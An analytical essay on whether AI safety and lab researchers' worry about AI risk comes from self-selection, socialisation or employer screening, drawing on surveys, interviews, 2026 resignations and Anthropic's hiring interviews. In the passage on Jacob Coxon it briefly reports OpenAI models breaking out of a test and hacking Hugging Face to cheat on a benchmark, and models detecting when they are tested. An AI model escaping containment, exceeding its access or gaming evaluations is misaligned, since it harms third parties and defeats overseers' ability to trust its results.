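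Field also ran an experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, an author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance, and people who read the warnings reacted much like those who read the magazine article. Five minutes of reading is very little compared with a year among worried colleagues, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that people adopt their colleagues' views. The result does suggest that sceptics need more than a first encounter with the argument to change their minds.

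### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, gives a different impression of how common the worry is. In June and July 2024, the team sent emails from University College London to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% of them started the questionnaire, and 4,260 gave usable answers. Roughly three quarters worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

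The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

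Other answers did differ by type of employer. People at companies were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their own main worry (7% against 4%). Concern about existential risk differed by belief about AGI, but not by type of employer. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting very powerful AI therefore seems to go with both fear and enthusiasm, as with the imaginary engineers Asha and Clara, who expected the same technology but hoped for opposite things from it.

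The similarity between academia and industry is evidence against a large gap in fear of extinction between universities and companies in general, but it doesn't show whether frontier labs differ. If about 850 of the replies came from outside universities, only around 30 of those mentioned existential risk, and they were spread over every kind of company and public body. An industry-wide average would hardly change even if the staff of two or three labs were far more worried than everyone else.

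The 3% figure could describe the same people as the 2023 survey, in which the typical researcher gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and be certain that fake videos are already distorting elections. She would count as worried about extinction if someone asked her for a probability, but if they asked what worries her most, she might well name the fake videos, and her 10% would go unrecorded.

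The results also depend on how O'Donovan and colleagues grouped the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories cover at most 10.4% of replies, since one reply could fall into several. A single category for losing control of advanced AI might have ranked near the top.

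Asking for a probability has its own weakness, because people will give a number whether or not they had one before. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine-learning researchers have no mental state that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent well. If so, comparing p(doom) across workplaces means comparing figures that safety staff have often discussed with colleagues to figures that academics made up on the spot. O’Donovan and colleagues make the related complaint that the 2023 survey's forecasting questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

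Researchers' answers differ again when the question is what should happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but researchers can also want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misuse, or because a 5% chance of extinction seems far too high to them.

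If so many AI researchers want a slowdown, wanting one can't be enough to make someone join a safety organisation, since most of them don't work at one. To find out whether this view affects job choice at all, surveys would need to compare how common it is at labs, universities and nonprofits.

### Lab researchers and academics on explosive progress

Interviews have treated frontier labs as a separate group, which the big surveys didn't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI builds better AI, which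 builds better AI still, until progress no longer depends on people.

Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Even so, 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The sample was far from random. The interviewers found seven people by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Academics who never think about the subject were unlikely to be invited, so the gap between labs and universities as a whole may be wider than the one in the interviews.

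Interviewees gave several explanations for the gap. Some at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join frontier labs, which is self-selection. One former lab researcher said that people inside had seen many arguments about what AI couldn't do turn out to be false. Others described cultural differences. Lab leaders encourage staff to discuss these scenarios, whereas a PhD student said that academics who raise them risk ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants thought that labs exaggerate because they depend on investors.

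If believers do move from universities to labs, they widen the gap between the two by lowering the share of believers at universities and raising it at labs. For example, if a department has ten researchers, four of whom expect an intelligence explosion, and two of those four leave for a lab, the share of believers in the department falls from 40% to 25% and the lab gains two, without anyone changing their mind. Universities may therefore be sceptical partly because some believers have left.

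The remark about ridicule also suggests that academics may believe more than they admit. If so, part of the gap is a difference in what people feel able to say. Field and colleagues made their participants anonymous, which should have helped them speak openly, but someone who has avoided a subject for years may not have thought it through, even in private.

The four former lab researchers had mixed views on how clear the path is. If lab culture creates the belief that the path is clear, that belief should fade after people leave, whereas it should last if people chose labs because they already held it. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right, and some may have left because they had never agreed with their colleagues.

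### Who answers, and who doesn't

About nine in ten of the people Field and the London team invited didn't take part. This matters if people who reply hold different views from those who don't, a problem called response bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had ignored her own invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She suspected that replies came disproportionately from junior people, who get less email, and from people keen to make themselves heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, which is a separate problem because it affects who was invited rather than who replied.

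How much response bias matters depends on its size. Let p be the true share of researchers who are worried about AI catastrophe, and suppose that worried people are k times as likely to reply as the rest. The share of worried people among the respondents, s, will then be

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and working backwards gives the true share:

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Suppose 40% of respondents are worried. If worried people were three times as likely to reply as unworried people, the true share is 18%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it is 31%. If unworried people were instead 1.5 times as likely to reply, it is 50%.

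One defender of the AI Impacts surveys has argued that it is implausible that people worried about catastrophe responded at two or three times the rate of everyone else. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, which gave them no obvious reason to do so. Response rates between known groups, such as academia and industry or junior and senior authors, differed by at most a factor of about 1.5. The defender therefore thought that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

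This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is indirect. AI Impacts could look up the seniority and employers of the people who ignored its emails, but not their opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk, and some people who recognised its name may have replied, or declined, for that reason. Still, only a very strong bias could make a rare worry appear among 40% of respondents. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, nearly one researcher in five would be worried.

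A comparison between workplaces can survive a good deal of response bias, provided the bias is the same everywhere. The formula can also be written as

s / (1 − s) = k × p / (1 − p)

so the bias multiplies the odds of being worried by the same number at every workplace. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people at a lab and 20% at a university are worried, and that worried people at both are twice as likely to reply. The survey will report 57% and 33%. Both figures are wrong, but the odds of being worried are still about 2.7 times as high at the lab.

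The comparison is misleading when the bias differs between workplaces, as it probably does. Worried lab employees may decline to respond for fear that a manager will learn what they said, while worried academics don't have that reason to decline. The survey would then understate worry at the lab. Most of Field's safety researchers were connected with the fellowship that Field was attending, so some may have replied as a favour to a colleague, whatever they thought about AI. That would make their answers more representative of the fellowship than the NeurIPS authors' answers are of NeurIPS, and the two groups harder to compare.

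### One snapshot, several histories

Even if response bias is small and the two-point gap between Field's safety researchers and industry staff is real, self-selection, screening and socialisation could each have produced it. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can learn a little more from a single survey by comparing newcomers with long-serving staff at the same workplace. If newcomers at a safety nonprofit are already as worried as people who have been there for ten years, the work may change few minds, or the early recruits may have arrived less worried and caught up. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two groups joined at very different times. Someone who took a safety job in 2016 chose an obscure field, while someone who joined in 2026 had read about AI risk in the newspapers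 for years. The long-serving staff also include only those who stayed.

Field and colleagues opened their interviews by asking each person what had brought them to their research. This question at least covers the time before the job, but the answers rely on memory, and people who changed their minds after joining may sincerely remember having always held their current views.

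## What people who joined say they believed beforehand

Researchers can rely less on memory by questioning people who are still trying to enter the field, such as students on an AI safety course or engineers looking for their first AI safety job.

### Surveys of newcomers

AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course on the risks from advanced AI, asked 61 participants what they would do next. The vast majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship, presumably in AI safety. Many also planned to keep reading or to work towards a degree. Most therefore seem to have wanted to work in the field before they had a post in it, as self-selection predicts. But the question was about plans, not beliefs, and people can want to work on AI safety because it is interesting or because the field is growing. The survey also reached people through LessWrong, an online forum whose members have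 argued about AI risk for many years, so many respondents had probably learned the arguments for worrying there long before they took a course.

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a broader survey in early 2021 of people who were already interested in it. Those working in industry were much keener than academics to hear about jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. One likely reason is that an engineer who wants to work on safety usually has to change employer, while a professor can change topic without moving. If so, counting job moves will miss some people whose beliefs changed what they work on.

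Neither survey provides much evidence about people who heard the arguments and weren't interested, or who never heard them. Vael Gates, who interviewed close to 100 AI researchers as a postdoc, found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, so the other 61% could hardly have chosen or refused a job because of it. When Gates asked about working on alignment, some interviewees said it was important and they would do it, and some had already tried. Others felt unqualified, or thought the field needed more published work before they could start. So people who agreed that the problem mattered ended up in different jobs, partly because they judged their own abilities differently.

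In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, an earlier round of the 2023 survey, researchers with five years' experience or less thought advanced AI more dangerous than their senior colleagues did. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety as a PhD student, also found the less experienced ones more sympathetic. People early in their careers are also the most likely to be choosing an employer. An organisation that hires mostly from this group will have a more worried staff than the profession as a whole, even if belief makes no difference to which young researchers apply. A fair test of self-selection would have to compare recruits with other people of the same age.

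In the same 2022 survey, researchers who had given more thought to human-level AI were more likely to see a serious risk. Here too, thinking about the subject may have caused the worry, or the worry may have come first.

Most of the evidence on what persuades people comes from those who tried to persuade them. Gates, Hobbhahn and others found that it helped to explain the problem without pushing, take criticism seriously and pass on papers that other academics respected. These are impressions from conversations, and a polite and curious listener may never change jobs.

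One group of researchers posted a questionnaire on effective altruist and AI safety forums to ask how people had first come across AI safety. They expected around 100 replies and planned to compare people's first exposure with their present attitudes. One reader who wanted to take part gave up because several compulsory questions had no answer they could honestly give. After the organisers revised the form, the same reader complained that it still required everyone to name the year they first heard of AI safety. The organisers replied that they had made the questions subjective on purpose.

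Even if respondents remembered perfectly, a survey like this would only reach people who went on to care about AI risk. Suppose 40 of 100 safety researchers say a particular book convinced them. To know whether the book changes minds, one would also need to know how many people read it and carried on as before.

### Do effective altruists arrive worried about AI?

Effective altruism supplied many early recruits, but surveys of its members suggest that people who joined the movement did not necessarily fear AI already. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the movement, finds that members as a whole rank global poverty about level with AI risk, or slightly ahead. AI risk and biosecurity (preventing engineered or natural pandemics) rank highest among the more than 500 respondents who work for effective altruist organisations, while less involved members lean more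 towards poverty.

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, got a different result in 2024 when it surveyed about 250 people who each spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. They rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 30% approved of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, which are meant to protect the distant future, and about 35% disapproved.

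The two teams argued about why their results differed. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could call all of them promising, whereas Rethink Priorities asked which causes should get priority. AE Studio also recruited from more than ten cause areas, so its sample probably included many people who had already chosen to work on something other than AI. Rethink Priorities' figures are the better guide to what the movement's staff think, because its sample was much larger. Both sets of figures show that many committed members don't put AI first.

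Rethink Priorities found more worry among more involved members. This could be because believers get more involved, because involvement persuades people, or because doubters drift away. Among members who were unhappy with the movement, 16% said one reason was that it focused too much on AI, existential risk or the long term, which hints that some doubters may leave. None of these surveys tracked the same members from their first meeting onwards, so it is unknown how much each explanation contributes.

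AE Studio also asked its respondents to guess each other's answers, and they greatly overestimated enthusiasm for longtermism. A newcomer who makes the same mistake might go along with a consensus that doesn't exist, or decide they don't belong in the movement and leave.

### Joining the community first

One newcomer, a Finnish data scientist, says she first came across the idea of a dangerous superintelligence in 2016, at a role-playing convention, where her character let one out of its confinement. The organisers explained afterwards that they had based the game on a real thought experiment. She remembers thinking that, fortunately, nobody would actually have to worry about it.

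In 2018 she started work as an AI developer at a large consulting firm and began going to meetings of a local effective altruism group, mostly to keep seeing friends from university. The first two members to talk to her about AI risk had studied philosophy. She knew far more about machine learning than they did, and spent a lunch explaining to one of them how it worked. The other recommended *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She borrowed it but soon gave up on it, and told the group that she would worry about military drones instead.

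Over the next few years she grew fonder of the movement, but the AI part began to bother her. She told herself at first that she didn't know enough to have an opinion, and later that her opinion didn't matter because she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk. She eventually read *Superintelligence* and took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. In 2022 she still had no settled view, and she noticed that she was afraid of deciding that AI risk was unimportant.

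Her friends clearly put some pressure on her without meaning to. It made her reluctant to reach the conclusion that would have set her apart from them, but it didn't convert her. If someone in that position takes a safety job, a survey on the first day might record them as worried about AI risk when they have only stopped arguing.

She also says that if she had known at the start how seriously the movement's leading figures took AI risk, she might have decided that effective altruism wasn't for her. She stayed because her local group hardly pressed the point. If the group had talked about AI at every meeting, she would probably have left, and the remaining members would then have looked more united even though no one had changed their mind.

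She also describes coming away from an 80,000 Hours careers podcast believing that work on AI safety required a PhD from a particular group at a top university, which left her sad but also relieved. A computer science student from her group took the same passage to mean that motivated people didn't need a PhD. Each heard something that suited what they already wanted to do, so the same information won't necessarily give two people the same reason to apply.

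### Worried before taking the job

In other cases the worry clearly came before the job. Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the beginning of 2019, on a new team that examined the beliefs behind the grantmaker's choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. He recalls that an early summary of the hypotheses they were testing was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He later led the team, and he left in autumn 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By then he had worked on the question for almost seven years. He and his colleagues had also published research on it, so there is evidence besides his memory that he took AI risk seriously before Anthropic employed him.

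It is harder to say whether his beliefs or his job came first at Open Philanthropy. He joined an organisation that already thought the danger plausible enough to set up a team to study it, and it paid him to find out whether the hypotheses were true. If he became more worried while he was there, that was socialisation, even though a survey of new staff at Anthropic would count it as a prior belief. The same goes for Karnofsky, who made the same move. People move between a fairly small number of organisations, so a belief that counts as "prior" at one was often formed at another.

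When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die, Axios reported. Because he wrote this as he joined, hindsight can't have shaped it. But he had led alignment work at OpenAI years before, so the statement shows only what he believed when he returned.

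Founders can't have picked up their beliefs from colleagues at a company that didn't yet exist. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman, who helped start OpenAI in 2015, says his personal motive was the belief that building AGI, and making it "a net good force in the world", would be one of the most exciting and valuable things anybody could do. This motive combines ambition with a belief about how powerful AI would become. He says "if" when describing the good outcome, so he allows that things might go badly, but he doesn't give fear as his reason. A founder can therefore start a lab with strong beliefs about AI that a question about p(doom) would hardly pick up.

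### Taking the job first

Geoffrey Hinton began to worry about AI late in a career spent trying to understand how thinking works. He had been at Google since it bought his company, and he left in 2023 and began giving interviews about the threat to humanity. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, so that unease can't have motivated his earlier work. ChatGPT was a rival's product, open to anyone, so even his change of mind after joining Google need not have come from anything particular to working there.

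Some people say they joined for the research itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since run AI at Tesla and started an education company, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He wrote that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he was eager to get back to research (Fortune, 2026). A researcher could have these reasons at almost any p(doom). They don't show that he has no fears about AI, since few people mention their worries when announcing a new job.

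### The resignations and replies of September 2026

Jacob Coxon also did pretraining research, and his is the best-documented case in which the worry seems to have grown at work. He was 27 and had studied mathematics at Cambridge before he went into AI. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In the same post he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and in a later post he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged researchers still at the labs to think about what the next few years would be like and to call for different conditions. The announcement drew more than 90 million views in less than a day.

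He had been at Anthropic for only four months (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), so he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He pointed to long-standing mathematical problems that AI had recently solved, and feared that similar progress in AI research would be self-reinforcing. He also mentioned an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Drawing on his daily work, he told Mills that models now detect when people are testing them and reason about it.

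Most of these things happened long after he took the OpenAI job, so they can't have put him off taking it. The mathematics and the break-out were also in the news, so an outsider might have become just as alarmed over the same months. Working with models that detect when they are being tested is closer to evidence only an insider would have, though labs and outside testers have published on that too.

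Asked whether he regretted his work, Coxon told Booth "definitely", but added that "the world did look very different three years ago" and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong. He may not have believed in the danger when he started, or he may equally have accepted the argument all along without absorbing it emotionally. He didn't say what probability he would have put on catastrophe in 2023, or why he chose OpenAI. The idea that AI could be catastrophic was not obscure, since that year the heads of both companies signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

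His second move, from OpenAI to Anthropic, is easier to interpret. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that he moved partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. So by spring 2026 he was worried enough about safety that it affected where he worked.

His career therefore includes three of the four processes in about three years: he became more worried after joining a lab, chose his next employer partly because of that worry, and then quit. If Anthropic had surveyed its new staff that spring, he would have looked like a clear case of self-selection, although he had probably formed much of the belief at a competitor. His move would also have made concern a little rarer at OpenAI and a little more common at Anthropic, similar to what happens when believers leave universities for labs.

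A steady flow of people like Coxon could produce the contrast he draws between OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well. He told Booth that OpenAI has many more people who are there only for the money or who haven't thought about the stakes. If he is right, different people chose the two companies for different reasons. But he also said that OpenAI staff were more guarded, partly because so much leaked, which made it hard to discuss such things candidly or to know what executives really thought. Some colleagues he thought unconcerned may just have kept quiet. He was also comparing years at one company with a few months at the other.

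Several people at the labs backed Coxon in public. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Zeteo collected this and other replies. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said it had been "literally my day job to think about how to stop that". Jason Wolfe at OpenAI said he didn't know what probability he put on literal extinction, but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and found the pace terrifying.

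These posts describe what people believed in September 2026 and don't explain why they joined. Wang describes a mood among her peers at the labs but doesn't say when it began. Thomas's offer suggests that he cares far more about the outcome than about his shares, but he may have come to feel that way last year or ten years ago. Turner's post comes closest to showing a reason for joining, since someone whose job is to prevent a catastrophe has quite likely thought about it before applying. But a researcher might take an alignment job because the problems are interesting and only later find them frightening.

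When there is no record of what someone believed before joining, their job title can mislead, as the coverage of Coxon shows. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as "a former safety researcher", although he had worked on making models more capable. The label makes him look like someone who joined the industry to reduce the danger, but his work makes it more likely that he joined for other reasons and later changed his mind.

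Staying at a lab doesn't show that someone is unworried either. Coxon talked to many colleagues before he left and found broad agreement that the industry was on a dangerous course. He told Booth that they stayed out of something close to resignation, because they thought the race would happen anyway and the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. People with that attitude may have arrived with it or settled into it once they had jobs they didn't want to leave.

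### Why these accounts may mislead

Even a modest number of false memories can substantially distort interview results. Suppose 100 people join a lab, 30 of them already worried about AI, and another 30 become worried over the following years. All 60 now say they fear AI. If 12 of the 30 who changed their minds sincerely remember having always been worried, 42 of the 60 (70%) will tell an interviewer that they were worried when they joined, although only 30 (50%) were.

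Altman's account shows how hard this is to rule out. His statement "I believed before then, I believed then I believe now" may be true, but a person who had forgotten years of doubt would say the same thing. The Finnish data scientist was more cautious and warned that others who were present might remember the events differently.

The accounts also come from people who volunteered or were asked to give them. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected video testimonials from current and former lab researchers for a public campaign, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. They included Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI and described the labs as racing each other more or less blindfolded. The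 campaign exists to let worried people speak to the public, so an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have had no reason to take part. The researchers also said that labs celebrate staff who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, worried employees have some reason to say less at work, and those who speak publicly are likely to be the most worried or have the least to lose.

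The worry extends well beyond the people who made videos or answered Coxon. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had called for tools to slow the automated development of AI, Nolan reported. But signatures, however many there are, don't show whether the signatories became concerned before or after they joined.

People also prefer to give motives that make them look good. "I joined because I wanted to make it safe" sounds better than "they offered me twice as much", and for many people both will be partly true. Someone who leaves in protest may instead be tempted to describe their earlier self as naive when they had known the argument and ignored it. Coxon's remark that the danger is easy to see with hindsight might be an example, or the danger might have been harder to see in 2023.

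Accounts that embarrass the person giving them deserve a little more trust, because people are unlikely to invent them. Coxon said that he regretted his work at the labs and had been slow to take in the risk, when he could have claimed that he went there to steer them from within. The data scientist admitted that she joined a movement for doing good largely to see her friends.

Giving up money is also evidence of what someone believes, though mainly of what they believe at the time. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it more believable that he was sincerely worried in September 2026, but it can't show what he thought when he took his first job in the industry.

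The most reliable evidence is something a person wrote before they wanted the job, as Carlsmith did. But people who publish on AI risk before joining a lab are likely to have had unusually strong views about it. Most recruits leave no such record, and a larger share of them probably came for the science or the salary. Anyone who relies only on people with such records will therefore tend to overestimate how often belief came first.

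## How employers screen for belief in their mission

Most people who join a frontier lab have published nothing about AI risk, but some had to discuss it in a job interview. If an employer rejects people for their answers, its new staff will differ from its applicants even before they start work. Anthropic's hiring is the best-documented example, because candidates, former employees and interview coaches have all described it.

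### Anthropic's culture interview

Mills reported in August 2026 that every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Candidates must also describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which may be why other applicants remember a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue.

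The interviewer can come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical test, according to a Chinese account of the process, Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026).

Anthropic raises its mission with candidates before that interview. In 2025 it asked them to answer "Why Anthropic?" on the application form in 200 to 400 words, written without AI (Fortune, 2025). The coaching firm interviewing.io, drawing on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026, warns in *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions* that candidates can fail the first half-hour call with a recruiter, partly on mission alignment.

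Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, probably deters some people from applying. It lists principles for staff, including "Put the mission first" and "Hold light and shade", which means keeping in mind that AI could bring both unprecedented risks and unprecedented benefits. Anthropic also offers to match employees' donations of their shares, up to a quarter of what it grants them. The match is worth a lot, but only to people who plan to give shares away. People whom the page attracts or deters are self-selecting, even though Anthropic wrote it to influence who applies.

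### When the money question began

Accounts of the stock question's history differ. Two former employees told Mills that it wasn't previously part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had a culture interview "since day one". According to extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), The Washington Post found support for her claim in an archived copy of the careers page and in the memories of former employees, who said that even back-office recruits had to take the interview.

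All of this can be true if the company has held the interview since it was founded and added the stock question later. In that case, people who joined in 2022 may have passed a different test from those who joined in 2025, which makes it harder to compare newcomers with long-serving staff.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls joining in late 2022, when the company had about forty people. A recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the founders had done. He couldn't tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. A pledge is a stronger test than a hypothetical question because candidates must give up equity to keep it, but those who suspect that the job depends on it have a selfish reason to agree.

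Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, apparently doubts that the interview still works. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) quoted a single anonymous source as saying he was concerned that new talent was coming for the money rather than the mission. The account drew a good deal of mockery. The Next Web reported that the engineer Gergely Orosz thought this was a strange complaint from Anthropic, which reportedly pays more than any other lab.

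If Amodei is right, the problem could affect most of the company. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) cites share prospectus figures showing that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so at least four in five of its staff joined in those 21 months. Amodei says the company was still turning down brilliant candidates who didn't fit its culture during that period.

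### Belief, motive and habit of mind

"Mission alignment" can mean at least three things to an interviewer: a belief (that AI is dangerous), a motive (putting the mission before money) or a habit of mind (being willing to disagree). A person can have any one of these without the others. Clara, the imaginary engineer who wants AI to cure diseases sooner, might give up all her shares for that cause while putting p(doom) at 1%.

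The stock question mainly tests motive, but imperfectly. Clara would be dismayed if Anthropic stopped, because she thinks stopping would lead to deaths, and an interviewer could easily mistake her dismay for greed. The question works as intended only with candidates who already accept that AI could be dangerous enough to justify stopping, so it also partly tests belief.

This screening may also penalise candour. Mills reported a Blind post by a candidate who had honestly told an interviewer that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". A person can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss, so interviewers who mark such people down will favour those who hide their disappointment.

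The evidence for a test of belief is thinner. Huxiu reports that candidates struggle in Anthropic's interviews if they raise only product-level risks, and that the interviewers prefer to discuss fundamental, large-scale ones. One candidate on Glassdoor thought the interviewers cared whether people could "reason seriously about the risks and benefits of advanced AI", which a well-read sceptic could do. Nobody who has described the interview mentions having to give a p(doom) or agree that extinction is likely.

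Several accounts suggest that interviewers reward disagreement. A reporter who had investigated Anthropic's process told Bloomberg that culture interviews at most companies check that the candidate isn't odd, whereas Anthropic's interviewers want people to be odd in many ways and to push back. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews to see how candidates actually think*, candidates should be ready to think critically about Anthropic itself. Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product, looks for generalists, people with little ego and "empiricists", by which he means people who drop a brilliant idea when a customer shows that it's wrong (Burleigh, 2026, *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*). People with any view of AI risk could have these habits of mind.

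| What the candidate has to do | What it mainly tests | How someone could do well without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain "Why Anthropic?" | Motive | Repeat the careers page in their own words |
| Imagine the stock at zero | Motive, and some belief | Say yes, since a hypothetical loss costs nothing |
| Discuss the risks of AI | Belief, or knowledge of the arguments | Learn the arguments without accepting them |
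| Describe a moral quandary | Habit of mind | Prepare a story with a coach |
| Criticise the company | Habit of mind | Choose a criticism that staff already make |

The reports of welcome disagreement suggest that Anthropic doesn't simply hire people who profess its beliefs, but its openness may have limits. The same Bloomberg reporter said that the company has a very defined sense of its culture and looks for particular people to fit it. An Anthropic hiring manager described the session to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a text message the Washington Post saw. The text may have been a joke, but it suggests that at least one hiring manager saw the interview as a test of commitment.

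Vendrov recalls a lunch in the early days, when the company had about forty people. A colleague said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. Another replied that some of them had come because the technology was really cool. There was an awkward pause, and someone changed the subject. So even when the company was that small, its hiring process had let in at least one person who said they had come for the technology. The pause suggests that this was uncomfortable to admit.

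### What other employers ask for

Other frontier labs seem to rely less on this kind of interview. MokaHR, which sells recruitment software, claims without giving a source that OpenAI screens hard for technical ability but doesn't make job offers depend on values as explicitly. The claim fits Coxon's impression that OpenAI had more people who were there only for the money, though he could have got the same impression if the two companies had interviewed identically but attracted different applicants.

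Google, which owns Google DeepMind, now lets candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews to see how well they work with AI, Huxiu reports, while Anthropic bans AI from its own. How well candidates use an AI tool shows almost nothing about whether they fear the technology.

Even if every lab tested for mission alignment, they would select different people because their missions differ. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which both Clara and the more worried Asha could support. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the universe. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. A candidate could be fully committed to xAI's or Meta's mission and still think the danger from AI is negligible.

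Safe Superintelligence asks recruits to worry about AI risk and still build quickly. When Ilya Sutskever and two others started the company in 2024, they wrote that they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stayed ahead. People who want to pause AI development, or who think safety needs no special effort, would probably not apply.

Some companies make speed or automation their mission. Three researchers founded Mechanize, a start-up, in 2025 to help automate the entire economy. An engineer who thinks automation is coming too fast would be unlikely to apply. A job advertisement that only asks for urgency or a fast pace is much weaker evidence of screening for belief, because start-ups of every kind want people who work quickly, and someone can write code fast while hoping the industry slows down.

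Safety organisations find it harder to separate commitment to the mission from belief about risk, because checking whether applicants care about reducing the danger from AI usually reveals whether they think there is one. Fellowships let supervisors hear what people think over several months, which tells them more than an hour's interview and is much harder to rehearse for. These organisations also recruit through places such as the 80,000 Hours job board, where most users had already settled on AI, so applicants may agree with one another before anyone interviews them.

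Not every safety job requires belief in the mission, though. A sceptic who expects advanced models to fail METR's tests could run those tests as well as anybody. Outsiders might find an alarming result more convincing if some of the people who produced it had expected the opposite.

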